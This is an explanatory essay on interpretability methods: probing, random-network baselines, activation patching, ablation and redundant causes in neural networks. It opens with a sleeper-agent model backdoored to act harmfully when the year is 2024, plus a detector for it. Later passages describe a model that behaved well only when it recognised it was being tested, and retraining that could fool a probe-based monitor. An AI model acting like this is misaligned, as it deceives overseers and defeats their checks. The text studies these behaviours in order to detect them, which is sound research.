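Some purposes require only a prediction. Barez and colleagues describe a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully when it gave 2024. Researchers built a detector for such models from the average difference between the model's activations when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector was built without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but it still gave a higher score to a triggered prompt than to a normal one in more than 99 per cent of comparisons. Like the sailor's barometer, a safety monitor of this kind only has to give a warning, so it does not matter whether the activations it measures help to produce the harm.

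Sometimes the presence of information matters even if the network doesn't use it. A hospital that shares a network's activations with a company may want to know whether the activations reveal patients' identities, even if the network's diagnoses never depend on identity. Ravichander and colleagues add that developers often build new systems on an existing network's activations. Information that the original network doesn't use may be useful to the new systems.

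Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, make a more ambitious case for correlations. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit every training example. The first requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires that no bracket closes before one has opened. The string ")(" satisfies only the first rule. All the networks reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the kinds of string used in training, but they differed in how they classified strings like this one, which were absent from training.

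Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule each network would follow, using only its activity on familiar strings. They looked for attention heads that distinguished places where the nesting rule was broken from places where it was not. Networks with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the new strings. The researchers then disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. In networks with one type of head, this made the nesting rule weaker, as expected if the heads helped to implement it. In networks with another type, it made the rule stronger, so these heads had been weakening the rule even though their presence was an equally good sign that a network followed it.

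A second experiment used 79 language models that turned statements into questions. Given "The cat that can swim will eat", a model that has learned the grammatical rule moves "will" to the front, while one that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Can the cat that swim will eat?" Models with an attention head that focused on the main verb's auxiliary usually followed the grammatical rule on new sentences, but disabling those heads made almost no difference.

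Li and colleagues compare their method to genetics, where a correlation between red hair and tolerance of painkillers can be informative before anyone knows the mechanism. They take an instrumentalist view, on which a scientific description is good if it predicts well, whether or not it identifies the real causes. In some networks the heads work against the rule, which is strong evidence against going further, as a regularity theorist might, and calling the heads causes of the rule. A better explanation is that training on nested brackets tends to produce both the heads and the rule, so the heads are a sign of how training went.

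Li and colleagues could find the correlation because they had hundreds of networks and knew both possible rules in advance, but someone with a single large model has no such population to learn from. Li and colleagues also cite a study by other researchers in which causal features predicted a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs better than non-causal features did, so causes may be the better predictors when an investigator can find them.

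Whether a prediction is good enough depends on what is going to change. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, separates three standards that a probe might meet:

| Standard | Test |
|---|---|
| Weak decodability | The probe works on new inputs of the same kind as its training inputs. |
| Strong decodability | The same probe still works after someone changes the features of the input on which the property depends. |
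| Steerability | Changing what the probe measures changes what the model does. |

If a robot always takes about a minute to stack some blocks, a probe for progress may be measuring elapsed time instead. The probe will work as long as every attempt takes about a minute, which is all that weak decodability requires. Knocking the tower down halfway through would expose the error, because elapsed time would keep increasing while progress returned to zero. A probe that passed this test would be a reasonable way to monitor the robot under such disturbances, even if the robot's decisions depended on a different record of its progress.

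To change a model's behaviour, developers need to know which information causes it, not just which information predicts it. If they delete a copy of a dangerous intention that the rest of the model doesn't use, the behaviour will continue. Retraining the model until a probe stops giving warnings can fail in the same way. The training might remove the behaviour, but it might instead change only the activations that the probe measures, just as moving a barometer's needle by hand changes the reading but not the weather. The probe would then also fail as a monitor, because its readings would no longer correlate with the behaviour.

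## Chance correlations and tests against random networks

A component can also appear to track a property by chance. Suppose someone tosses a coin every morning for 20 days, and a storm follows seven of the ten heads but only three of the ten tails. The coin has no connection with the weather, so over 2,000 days storms would almost certainly follow heads and tails about equally often. A longer record would confirm the correlation between barometer readings and storms, which have a common cause. More data can separate chance correlations from lasting ones, but it would not show that a regularity is accidental if it holds throughout history, as the absence of mile-wide gold spheres does.

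### How many correlations chance produces

Correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means none. Two unrelated quantities rarely have a correlation of exactly zero in a sample. With n cases, the correlation is typically about 1/√n in size, which is 0.06 for 300 cases and 0.006 for 30,000.

A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the observed one if the two quantities were unrelated. By a common convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 0.05. With 300 cases, any correlation above about 0.11 or below about −0.11 is significant. Unrelated quantities produce a significant correlation 5 per cent of the time.

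Suppose an investigator tests 20 directions in each of a network's 12 layers for a correlation with sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative), using a significance threshold of 0.05. If none of the 240 directions is connected with sentiment and the tests are independent, the average number of false positives is 240 × 0.05 = 12. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>240</sup>, or more than 99.999 per cent.

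Each of those 12 directions has only a 5 per cent chance of passing again on a fresh set of texts, so on average fewer than one would. But about 11 of the other directions would pass for the first time. Retesting on new data therefore identifies particular false positives without making the next search less likely to produce them.

Investigators can correct for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 240, or about 0.0002. This keeps the probability of even one false positive at or below 5 per cent. However, with 300 texts, a correlation must now exceed about 0.21 to be significant, so the test will miss many real but weaker correlations.

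The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. If 40 directions pass at a rate of 10 per cent, about four may be false positives.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, showed that running many tests without correction can produce false positives. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. The scanner divided the space into small blocks, and they tested whether the signal in each block changed when a photograph appeared. A typical brain scan has about 130,000 blocks, so even at a significance level of 0.001, testing them all would produce 130 false positives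 on average. The researchers found one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. After correction, no active blocks remained, even at an allowed error rate of 25 per cent.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, ran a similar demonstration on the language model BERT. They randomized all its weights, so the network had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the words of each sentence. They then found the directions along which these averages varied most, and several correlated with sentiment at the 5 per cent significance level. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not been trained on.

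Correcting for the number of directions removes the correlations, as it did for the salmon, but the probe still succeeds because a random network passes on information about its input. The network assigns each word a random list of numbers and uses the same list every time the word occurs. Suppose "great" gets (0.3, −1.1) and "awful" gets (−0.8, 0.4). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives 1.4 for "great" and −1.2 for "awful", so it can tell them apart. Random layers mix these numbers with those of other words but don't erase all the differences.

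The probe's success therefore reflects a common cause. A reviewer's opinion influences both the sentiment label and the choice of words, and the words determine the activations. More reviews would confirm the correlation, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

The same limit applies to corrections for multiple comparisons among the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in a network's activations. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) examined 512 features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar gave each feature an artificial counterpart that had similar correlations with the other features but added no information about the sentiment of film reviews. A feature passed if it predicted sentiment better than its counterpart by a large enough margin. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent,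 129 features passed.

Enkhbayar concludes that these features are genuine and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. But the procedure controls only for chance correlations. Features of an untrained network could also pass if they responded to words such as "awful".

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

Méloux and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on random networks. For a probe, the test has four steps:

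1. Train the probe on the trained network's activations and measure its accuracy.
2. Create B networks of the same design with random weights, and train and test a new probe on each.
3. Count the random networks whose probes do at least as well. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k) / (B + 1).
4. Compare the trained network's accuracy with the random networks' average, to see how large the difference is.

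If three of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The fourth step matters because a comparison with guessing can greatly exaggerate the effect of training. Suppose guessing is right 50 per cent of the time, probes on random networks average 70 per cent, and the probe on the trained network reaches 80 per cent. The probe on the trained network is 30 points better than guessing but only 10 points better than the average for random networks.

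In the first version of their paper, Méloux and colleagues applied the test to BERT using 20 random networks and 1,000 film-review sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks, although the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. With only 20 random networks, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the trained network outperforms them all, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that training made no difference.

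They also trained probes to identify parts of speech. Probes on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random networks, but this margin was much smaller than their margin over always choosing the most common label. The test can therefore confirm some findings as well as reject others.

Their third example concerns whether a language model has learned where places are. The researchers trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's activations on place names, and scored each probe by the share of the variation in location it explained. In a revised version of the paper, they compared the model with 100 networks that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights in all later layers.

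The word vectors alone scored about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced the score to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers scored slightly higher than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. A small gap can be this many standard deviations when the random networks all score nearly the same. The later layers added something, but most of what the probe could recover was already in the word vectors.

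The test also needs correction when an investigator applies it to many layers. For 12 layers, the Bonferroni limit is 0.05 / 12, or about 0.004. With B random networks, the p-value cannot be lower than 1 / (B + 1), so reaching that limit takes at least 239 random networks.

### Choosing the comparison to fit the claim

Keeping the trained word vectors suited the question about place names because it isolated the contribution of the later layers. It could not show whether training had put geographical information into the word vectors themselves. Different claims need different comparisons:

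| Claim | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|
| The activations are related to the labels at all. | The same network with the labels shuffled |
| Training made the information easier to decode. | Networks with all weights random |
| The later layers improved on the word vectors. | Networks with trained word vectors and random later layers |
| One particular layer made the difference. | The same network with only that layer's weights random |
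| Training on this task made the difference. | Networks trained on other tasks |

Shuffling the labels is often too easy a test. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks that solve equations from physics, in which a quantity such as temperature usually changes smoothly between neighbouring points. Even an untrained network's activations change smoothly, so the two can easily correlate. Shuffling the values destroys the smoothness, and every concept in the study passed that test comfortably. *PhysSAE* therefore uses a harder test, which compares each concept's score with the scores from five untrained networks and at least 15 trained on other equations. A concept passes only if its score exceeds 95 per cent of those scores.

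### Interpretable features in random language models

Many researchers judge a sparse autoencoder by whether people or language models can describe its features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether this standard depends on what the underlying model has learned. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of the same models.

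A language model then read passages in which a feature was active and wrote a description of it. The model next received passages with certain words marked and had to judge from the description whether the marks showed where the feature was active. The feature's score rose with the accuracy of these judgements.

The trained and random versions of the largest model scored similarly, but in the smallest models the random versions scored lower. Heap and colleagues also ran trained models with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, and the scores fell almost to chance. High scores therefore required consistent information about words, but not trained weights.

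The features did differ in how widely their activity was spread over different words, which Heap and colleagues measured using entropy. A feature active on only one word has an entropy of zero, while one spread equally over eight words has an entropy of three bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, because many features responded to only one word or a few. Such features are easy to describe, which helps to explain the high scores. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores cannot establish that autoencoders learn more from trained models than from random ones.

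Other measures better distinguish trained models from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high description scores for a random version of the language model GPT-2, but the random model's features did not reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from different starting values. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features directly in models' activations. It found none that met its standard in random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in a random Mistral 7B. The random models still scored above chance, which the study attributes to similarities between word vectors that persist through random layers.

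An investigator can also test whether the autoencoder has found directions that the language model uses by keeping the model trained and randomising part of the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed either the directions or the patterns of activity at random and trained the rest. The best of these versions scored 0.87 on descriptions, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On a test of precise changes to the model's factual answers, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the trained parts can still learn a good deal, so these versions are not wholly random. Still, the scores are poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

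### Information added by training but not used

If decoding works clearly better on a trained network than on suitable random networks, that is good evidence that training made some information easier to decode. But the comparison uses only recorded activations, so it cannot show that the network uses the information, and several accounts of how the network works may still fit the same activations.

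In the experiment on verb tense by Ravichander and colleagues, much of the information about tense came from the earlier training of the word vectors. A probe could therefore easily detect tense more accurately in such a network than in fully random ones, even though tense was useless for the network's task.

Conversely, a network can use information that random networks also pass on. A trained BERT might classify a review as negative because of a signal from the word "awful", even if a probe could find that signal equally well in an untrained BERT. To find out whether the classification depends on the signal, an investigator has to change the signal and see whether the classification changes.

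## Measuring a component's effect by changing it

Interventions on a network have an advantage over interventions on the weather or the human body, because the network's weights already show which parts influence which. Medical researchers have to work this out before they can predict what a drug will do. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes networks as "complete" causal graphs, since their components and connections fully determine how each input becomes an output. But nearly every component has some connection to the output, so the graph alone does not show which components matter for a particular behaviour, or how much.

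### Activation patching step by step

Mueller explains the usual procedure with an example from grammar. After "The manager", a language model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The managers" it should prefer "are". We can measure the preference by subtracting the logit for "are" from the logit for "is". Suppose an investigator wants to know how much one attention head contributes to it:

1. Run the model on "The manager", and record the score and the head's activation. The score is +3.
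2. Run the model on "The managers". The score is −2.
3. Run the model on "The managers" again, but replace the head's activation with the one from step 1 and let the later layers compute as usual. The score is now +1.

The two inputs produce scores 5 points apart, and replacing one activation raised the score by 3 points. The share of the difference that it restored is

(1 − (−2)) / (3 − (−2)) = 3/5 = 60%

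The change of 3 points is the head's indirect effect, the part of the input's influence on the output that passes through the head. If F is the score and a′ is the replacement activation, the indirect effect is F under do(a = a′) minus F in the undisturbed run.

The result is informative only if the replaced component is narrow enough. If the investigator replaced the model's entire state at the last word, at any layer, the score would return to +3 because the two inputs differ only in that word. This would restore 100 per cent of the difference without showing which part of the state was responsible.

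Barez and colleagues warn that percentages can also mislead when the two original scores are close together. If the scores are +0.1 and −0.1, a replacement that raises the score from −0.1 to +0.5 restores 300 per cent of the difference. A replacement that moves the score the wrong way gives a negative percentage.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a version of this procedure to study how a model recalls facts. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The model completed a prompt about the Space Needle with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" much less probable, and then restored the original states one at a time. The answer came back when they restored either blocks of ordinary units in early layers at the words "Space Needle" or attention in later layers at the final word.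 Meng and colleagues concluded that the model first retrieves the fact and then moves it to where the prediction takes place. Restoring a state shows that it can carry the answer forward, but does not show that the model stores the fact there.

### Restoring and removing a component

An investigator can also do the reverse, as Mueller does, by running the model on "The manager" with the head's activation from "The managers". This removes the head's usual contribution.

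| Run | Input | Source of the head's activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The manager | The manager | +3 |
| Altered | The managers | The managers | −2 |
| Restoring | The managers | The manager | +1 |
| Removing | The manager | The managers | +2 |

In this example, restoring the head recovers 60 per cent of the difference, but removing it loses only 20 per cent. Both figures are correct because the two tests measure different things. Restoration shows how much of the preference the head can produce when the rest of the network is processing a plural noun. Removal shows how much of the preference depends on the head when the rest of the network is processing a singular one. If the model needs two heads together, restoring either alone has no effect, while removing either destroys the preference. The reverse happens if either head is enough. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend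 testing in both directions before calling a component the mechanism of a behaviour.

Researchers can test a group of components in the same way. Barez and colleagues call a group necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour persists when all activations outside the group are replaced with those from the altered input. They report that small groups rarely pass both tests fully, and that a group typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour.

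### What to put in a component's place

Ablation means removing a component's contribution, and the size of the measured effect depends on what replaces it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 after singular nouns, 8 after plural nouns and 9 on average, and adds its activation directly to the score for "is". After "The manager", setting the unit to zero lowers the score by 10, setting it to its average lowers the score by 1, and patching in its value from "The managers" lowers the score by 2.

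Replacing the unit's activation with zero exaggerates its contribution to agreement, because this also removes a large constant that the later layers always receive. Mueller says that researchers generally do not consider setting activations to zero principled unless zero is the component's normal value. Zero is the normal value for the features of a sparse autoencoder, most of which are inactive on any given input.

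*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to replacing input words with zeros or random words. A model not trained on such inputs has to extrapolate, so its response may reveal little about how the original words affected its output.

Patching avoids unnatural values for the component itself, but it detects only what differs between the two inputs. For example, a component that signals that a verb should come next does so after both "manager" and "managers". Swapping its activations changes nothing, even if the model could not predict "is" without it. Replacing its activation with an average over general text might reveal its role.

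Experiments on sparse autoencoder features need a further control, because rewriting the model's state as a sum of features introduces errors. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore compares each edited run with a run in which the autoencoder rewrites the state without any edit, so the difference between the two is due to the edited feature.

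### Estimating effects without testing every component

Testing components one at a time requires a separate run for each. The reward models that Nadaf studied have 64 components if we count only whole blocks, so one pair of answers requires 64 patched runs. But many models have thousands of attention heads and units. Their effects also do not simply add up. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka Attribution* that a complete account of n components would require testing every combination, which takes 2<sup>n</sup> runs, or about 18 quintillion for 64 components.

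Investigators therefore often estimate the effects. An attribution method gives each component a score for its importance to an output, and many methods calculate the score from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes slightly. Training already relies on the same calculation for weights, and a single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for every activation. The estimated effect of a replacement is

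gradient × (new activation − old activation)

This is accurate when the output changes at a constant rate between the two activations, but it can be very inaccurate otherwise. Suppose the attention head's activation is a single number, 2 after "The managers" and 6 after "The manager", and a later unit passes on only the amount above 3. Restoring the head raises the score by 3, as before. But at an activation of 2, a slight increase has no effect, so the gradient is zero. Multiplying it by the difference between the activations, 4, gives an estimated effect of zero.

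A method called integrated gradients averages the gradient over the path from 2 to 6. The gradient is 0 for the first quarter of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 0.75 and the estimate is 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is correct. But following a separate path for each component would require many runs, so investigators usually shift the whole input gradually from one example to the other and calculate every component's gradients along the way. The estimates for individual components may then be wrong again.

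Estimates also depend on the direction of the replacement. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) calculated them in both directions for the same prompts. The estimates for restoring components had a long tail reaching about 1.2, whereas those for removing components clustered within about 0.04 of zero. In both directions, the estimates for the great majority of components were almost exactly zero.

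Other methods learn the scores. In Arora and colleagues' method, each training step picks a random number k. The k components with the highest scores mostly keep their original activation, while the others take most of theirs from the altered input. The method then adjusts the scores to make the model keep its original answer more often. Over many steps, this produces a ranking meant to work for groups of any size.

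Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 on a standard benchmark, where the next best entry scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how much of the original score difference remains as the investigator keeps more or fewer of the top-ranked parts. A ranking that preserved the original difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected parts often favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, probably because the selection leaves out parts that reduce the difference. The selection is useful for finding what promotes an answer, but it does not faithfully reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second measure, based on how often the reduced model still scores the right answer higher.

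### Judging an attribution by its predictions

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that attribution scores approximate the effects of interventions but "are not themselves causal". A gradient gives the exact effect of an extremely small intervention, so it is more than a correlation. But investigators usually want to know the effects of large changes, which the score only predicts.

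Madsen and colleagues, a team at the company Guide Labs, propose judging attributions by whether such predictions come true. They require an attribution to predict the effect of an intervention before anyone runs it. If Δ is the observed change in a logit and Δ̂ the predicted change, the attribution meets the standard when

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where ξ is a tolerance fixed in advance. They also require the intervention to be of a kind that the model's training prepared it for.

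Barez and colleagues suggest two similar measures, the correlation between scores and effects and the average error. The two can give different results. If an attribution gives scores of 1, 2 and 3 where the real effects are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect but the average error is 18. Such scores would help in choosing which cases to examine first, but not in predicting how much an edit will change the output. The direct contributions in Nadaf's reward models hardly correlated with the effects of patching, so they failed even the correlation test, which is the weaker of the two.

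Guide Labs built the language model Steerling-8B to meet its own standard. Just before the output, the model splits its state into parts labelled with human concepts plus an unlabelled remainder, and each logit is an exact sum of their contributions. Removing a concept's contribution therefore changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. This guarantee covers only the last step, not how the earlier layers determined which concepts were present. It also doesn't ensure that the labels are right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a part labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Removing that part would have the predicted effect, but the label would give people the wrong explanation for it.

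### What each kind of evidence permits

In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, a probe shows only that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and patching shows only that changing the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. Counterfactual evidence, Pearl's third level, could show that a particular change would have made the model refuse one prompt that tricked it, but not that the same change would work on other prompts.

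Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary patching does not reach the third level. To answer a counterfactual question, an investigator has to infer the background conditions of the actual run, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. In their view, patching performs only the second of these steps.

This requirement seems too strict for questions about activations. If the prompt stays the same and nothing random happens before the model computes its logits, there are no hidden conditions to infer, and running the model again with the changed activation gives the answer. The requirement matters more for questions about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as dangerous. To answer that, an investigator must know which activations amount to recognising danger, which the network's wiring does not show. Joshi and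 colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

### How often claims go beyond the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also collected 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models, and compared the level that each claim's method could support with the level that its wording suggested. For example, they classed patching as evidence about interventions, but phrases such as "the circuit" or "this head performs the task" as third-level claims, because these suggest that nothing else could perform the task.

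One claim had no valid score. Of the other 185 claims, 99 (53.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 44 to 63 per cent) could be read as stronger than the evidence. The wording was one level too high in 76 of these and two levels too high in 23. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere in the papers, so lack of space does not explain the rate.

"About half" is a rough estimate. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations under human oversight, and 84 per cent of the 43 claims checked against the original papers needed no correction. Seven language models then classified all the claims again, and the share classified as overstated ranged from 34 to 66 per cent, depending on the model. Their agreement about the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This was below the threshold of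 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The models may also share biases from similar training data, so even good agreement would not prove them right.

The rate also depends on how a few common words are read. The annotators treated "encodes" as a third-level claim, although many researchers use it to mean only "is decodable from", and a checklist in the same paper gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an association claim. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that qualified only because of such conventional phrases, the rate fell to 47 per cent. They also ignored hedges such as "may" when assigning levels, though they found explicit hedges in only three of the 99 cases. They stress that the survey measures how readers could misunderstand the papers, not how many of the findings are wrong.

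### Is success on a task enough?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs such precise causal claims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why a Google DeepMind team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now judges methods by proxy tasks, measurable tasks that stand in for a larger goal. A proxy task is good if success on it would convince the researchers of progress towards that goal.

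Their own work on sparse autoencoders led them to this view. For much of 2024, they measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but they could not tell how much a given improvement mattered. They learned more by testing the prediction that probes built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data, which seems to have been mostly false.

They also cite an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. The researchers learned that the original result was unreliable without needing a complete account of how the model recognises tests.

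Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that predict success on the proxy but failure on the real goal. They point to steering directions that work poorly on unfamiliar inputs and edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. They argue that causal analysis can identify in advance which assumption must hold and what will go wrong if it doesn't.

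The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can optimise too hard for a proxy, and give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. They recommend testing methods on different kinds of data, which is one way to rule out the explanations that worry Joshi and colleagues. Proxy tasks are often enough for choosing between methods, especially when researchers can check the results directly.

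But the audit leaves the causal question open. The 8 per cent figure reflects behaviour previously hidden by the model's awareness of being tested only if the subtraction reduced that awareness without making the model behave worse in some other way. One check is to subtract unrelated directions of the same size and see whether misaligned behaviour also appears.

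## Redundant causes and other limits of interventions on components

The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the worry that an intervention might have an effect for the wrong reason. An intervention can also have no effect even though the component it removes was helping to produce the output, because something else is enough to produce the same output. This is a problem for interpreting ablations using Hume's counterfactual formula, "without *c*, no *e*".

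### Two rocks and one bottle

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a glass bottle. The rocks hit it at the same moment, and either would have broken it alone. This is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are each enough for the effect. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw is a cause under the counterfactual formula, even though the bottle would not have broken if both had missed.

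Now suppose that Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause produces the effect before another can. Suzy's throw broke the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, so the formula misses the actual cause. Mueller takes these cases from the philosopher Ned Hall and argues that researchers who remove one component at a time will miss causes in the same way.

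Lewis did not require an effect to depend directly on its cause, only that a chain of dependence connect them. This works if Billy will throw a rock at a bottle only if Suzy does not. Once her rock is in the air and he has put his down, the breakage depends on her rock's flight, and the flight depends on her throw. The chain fails if Billy's rock is also in the air, because the bottle would then break whatever happened to Suzy's. Lewis later counted influence on how or when an effect happens as causation too, which helps here because the bottle would have broken a moment later without Suzy's rock. It does not help if the rocks arrive together and either alone would have broken the bottle just as both did.

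Mackie's regularity theory handles overdetermination easily. The bottle breaks if and only if Suzy's rock or Billy's rock hits it. Each hit is sufficient alone and both occurred, so both are causes. Pre-emption is harder, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Strevens argued in 2007 that Mackie's original theory can handle it too. One way is to describe each cluster of conditions more fully. Billy's throw breaks the bottle only if the bottle is still standing when his rock arrives. Suzy's rock had already broken it, so Billy's cluster was incomplete.

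Lawyers face the same difficulty. Suppose two factories each discharge enough poison to kill all the fish in a river. Each owner could argue that the fish would have died anyway. Richard Wright proposed a test close to Mackie's, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each discharge passes because it is necessary to a sufficient set that leaves out the other.

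### A network with a spare unit

We can build overdetermination into a very small network. It has an input x, which is 0 or 1, and two units that copy it. The output is the larger of the two:

- a = x
- b = x
- y = max(a, b)

| Run | x | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undisturbed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(a = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(b = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(a = 0, b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

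Removing either unit alone does not change the output, but removing both does. The network's runs without intervention are the same as those of the earlier two-unit network, in which the output did not depend on a. Removing only a leaves the output at 1 in both networks, so an investigator who does only that cannot tell whether a is a redundant cause or has no effect on the output.

As before, the undisturbed runs do not help a regularity theorist, because no input makes a and b differ, and only interventions can fill in the rows of the table where they do.

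Once the interventions are in the table, the theorist can use them better than someone who applies the counterfactual formula to one unit at a time. Consider the run in which b is 0 and a is 1. The one-at-a-time test treats it as evidence about b, and concludes that b made no difference. But the run also shows that a is enough for the output when b is absent. Likewise, the run in which a is 0 shows that b is enough when a is absent. With both at 0, the output is 0. The complete regularity is therefore

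a ∨ b ↔ y

Both alternatives are needed, because each covers a run that the other does not. Both units are active when the input is 1, so both count as causes of the output.

An investigator can also find these units by restoring them, as in the previous section. If the input is 0, setting either a or b to 1 makes the output 1. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn this into a general procedure. They search a model once by removing connections and once by restoring them. A connection that only removal detects belongs to a group whose members are all needed, and one that only restoration detects belongs to a group in which any member is enough. If both searches detect a connection, its effect adds to the others. If one search is more sensitive than the other, the procedure can put some additive connections in the wrong group.

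Even using both tests on single units is not always enough. Suppose that three units copy the input and the output is 1 when at least two of them are 1. With an input of 1, removing any one unit leaves two, so the output stays at 1. With an input of 0, restoring any one unit is too little, so the output stays at 0. Both tests miss all three units. A full table of the eight combinations gives

(a ∧ b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (b ∧ c) ↔ y

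Each unit is an INUS condition here, since it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair. But no one can fill in such a table for a large model, because it would have too many rows.

### Compensation in language models

Mueller wrote in 2024 that no one had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When components have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing one component lowers the output at least slightly. But researchers often keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold. Suppose that two units each contribute 0.9 to a total that cannot rise above 1. Removing one lowers the total by only 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 1. With a threshold of 0.2, an investigator who tests the units separately would discard both.

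*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of something like pre-emption in a language model with 7 billion weights. As the model completed 1,209 factual statements, the researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the fall in the predicted word's logit.

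Some earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because certain training methods randomly switch off parts of the network. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without this, so it cannot be the only cause. In their examples, a later attention layer compensated by increasing its contribution, and some late blocks of ordinary units, which normally lower the leading word's logit, compensated by lowering it less.

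Later work has examined individual attention heads, mainly in the small model GPT-2. In the standard task, the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and it should continue with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the three heads but held the backups at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

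Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, then ranking the heads by how much their effect grows. If we pick one of the eight backups and one other head at random, the backup ranks higher about 94 per cent of the time. The figure for the best method that used only the intact model was about 67 per cent. As a check, they instead removed other sets of three heads that disturbed the model about as much, and the method then did no better than chance at finding the backups.

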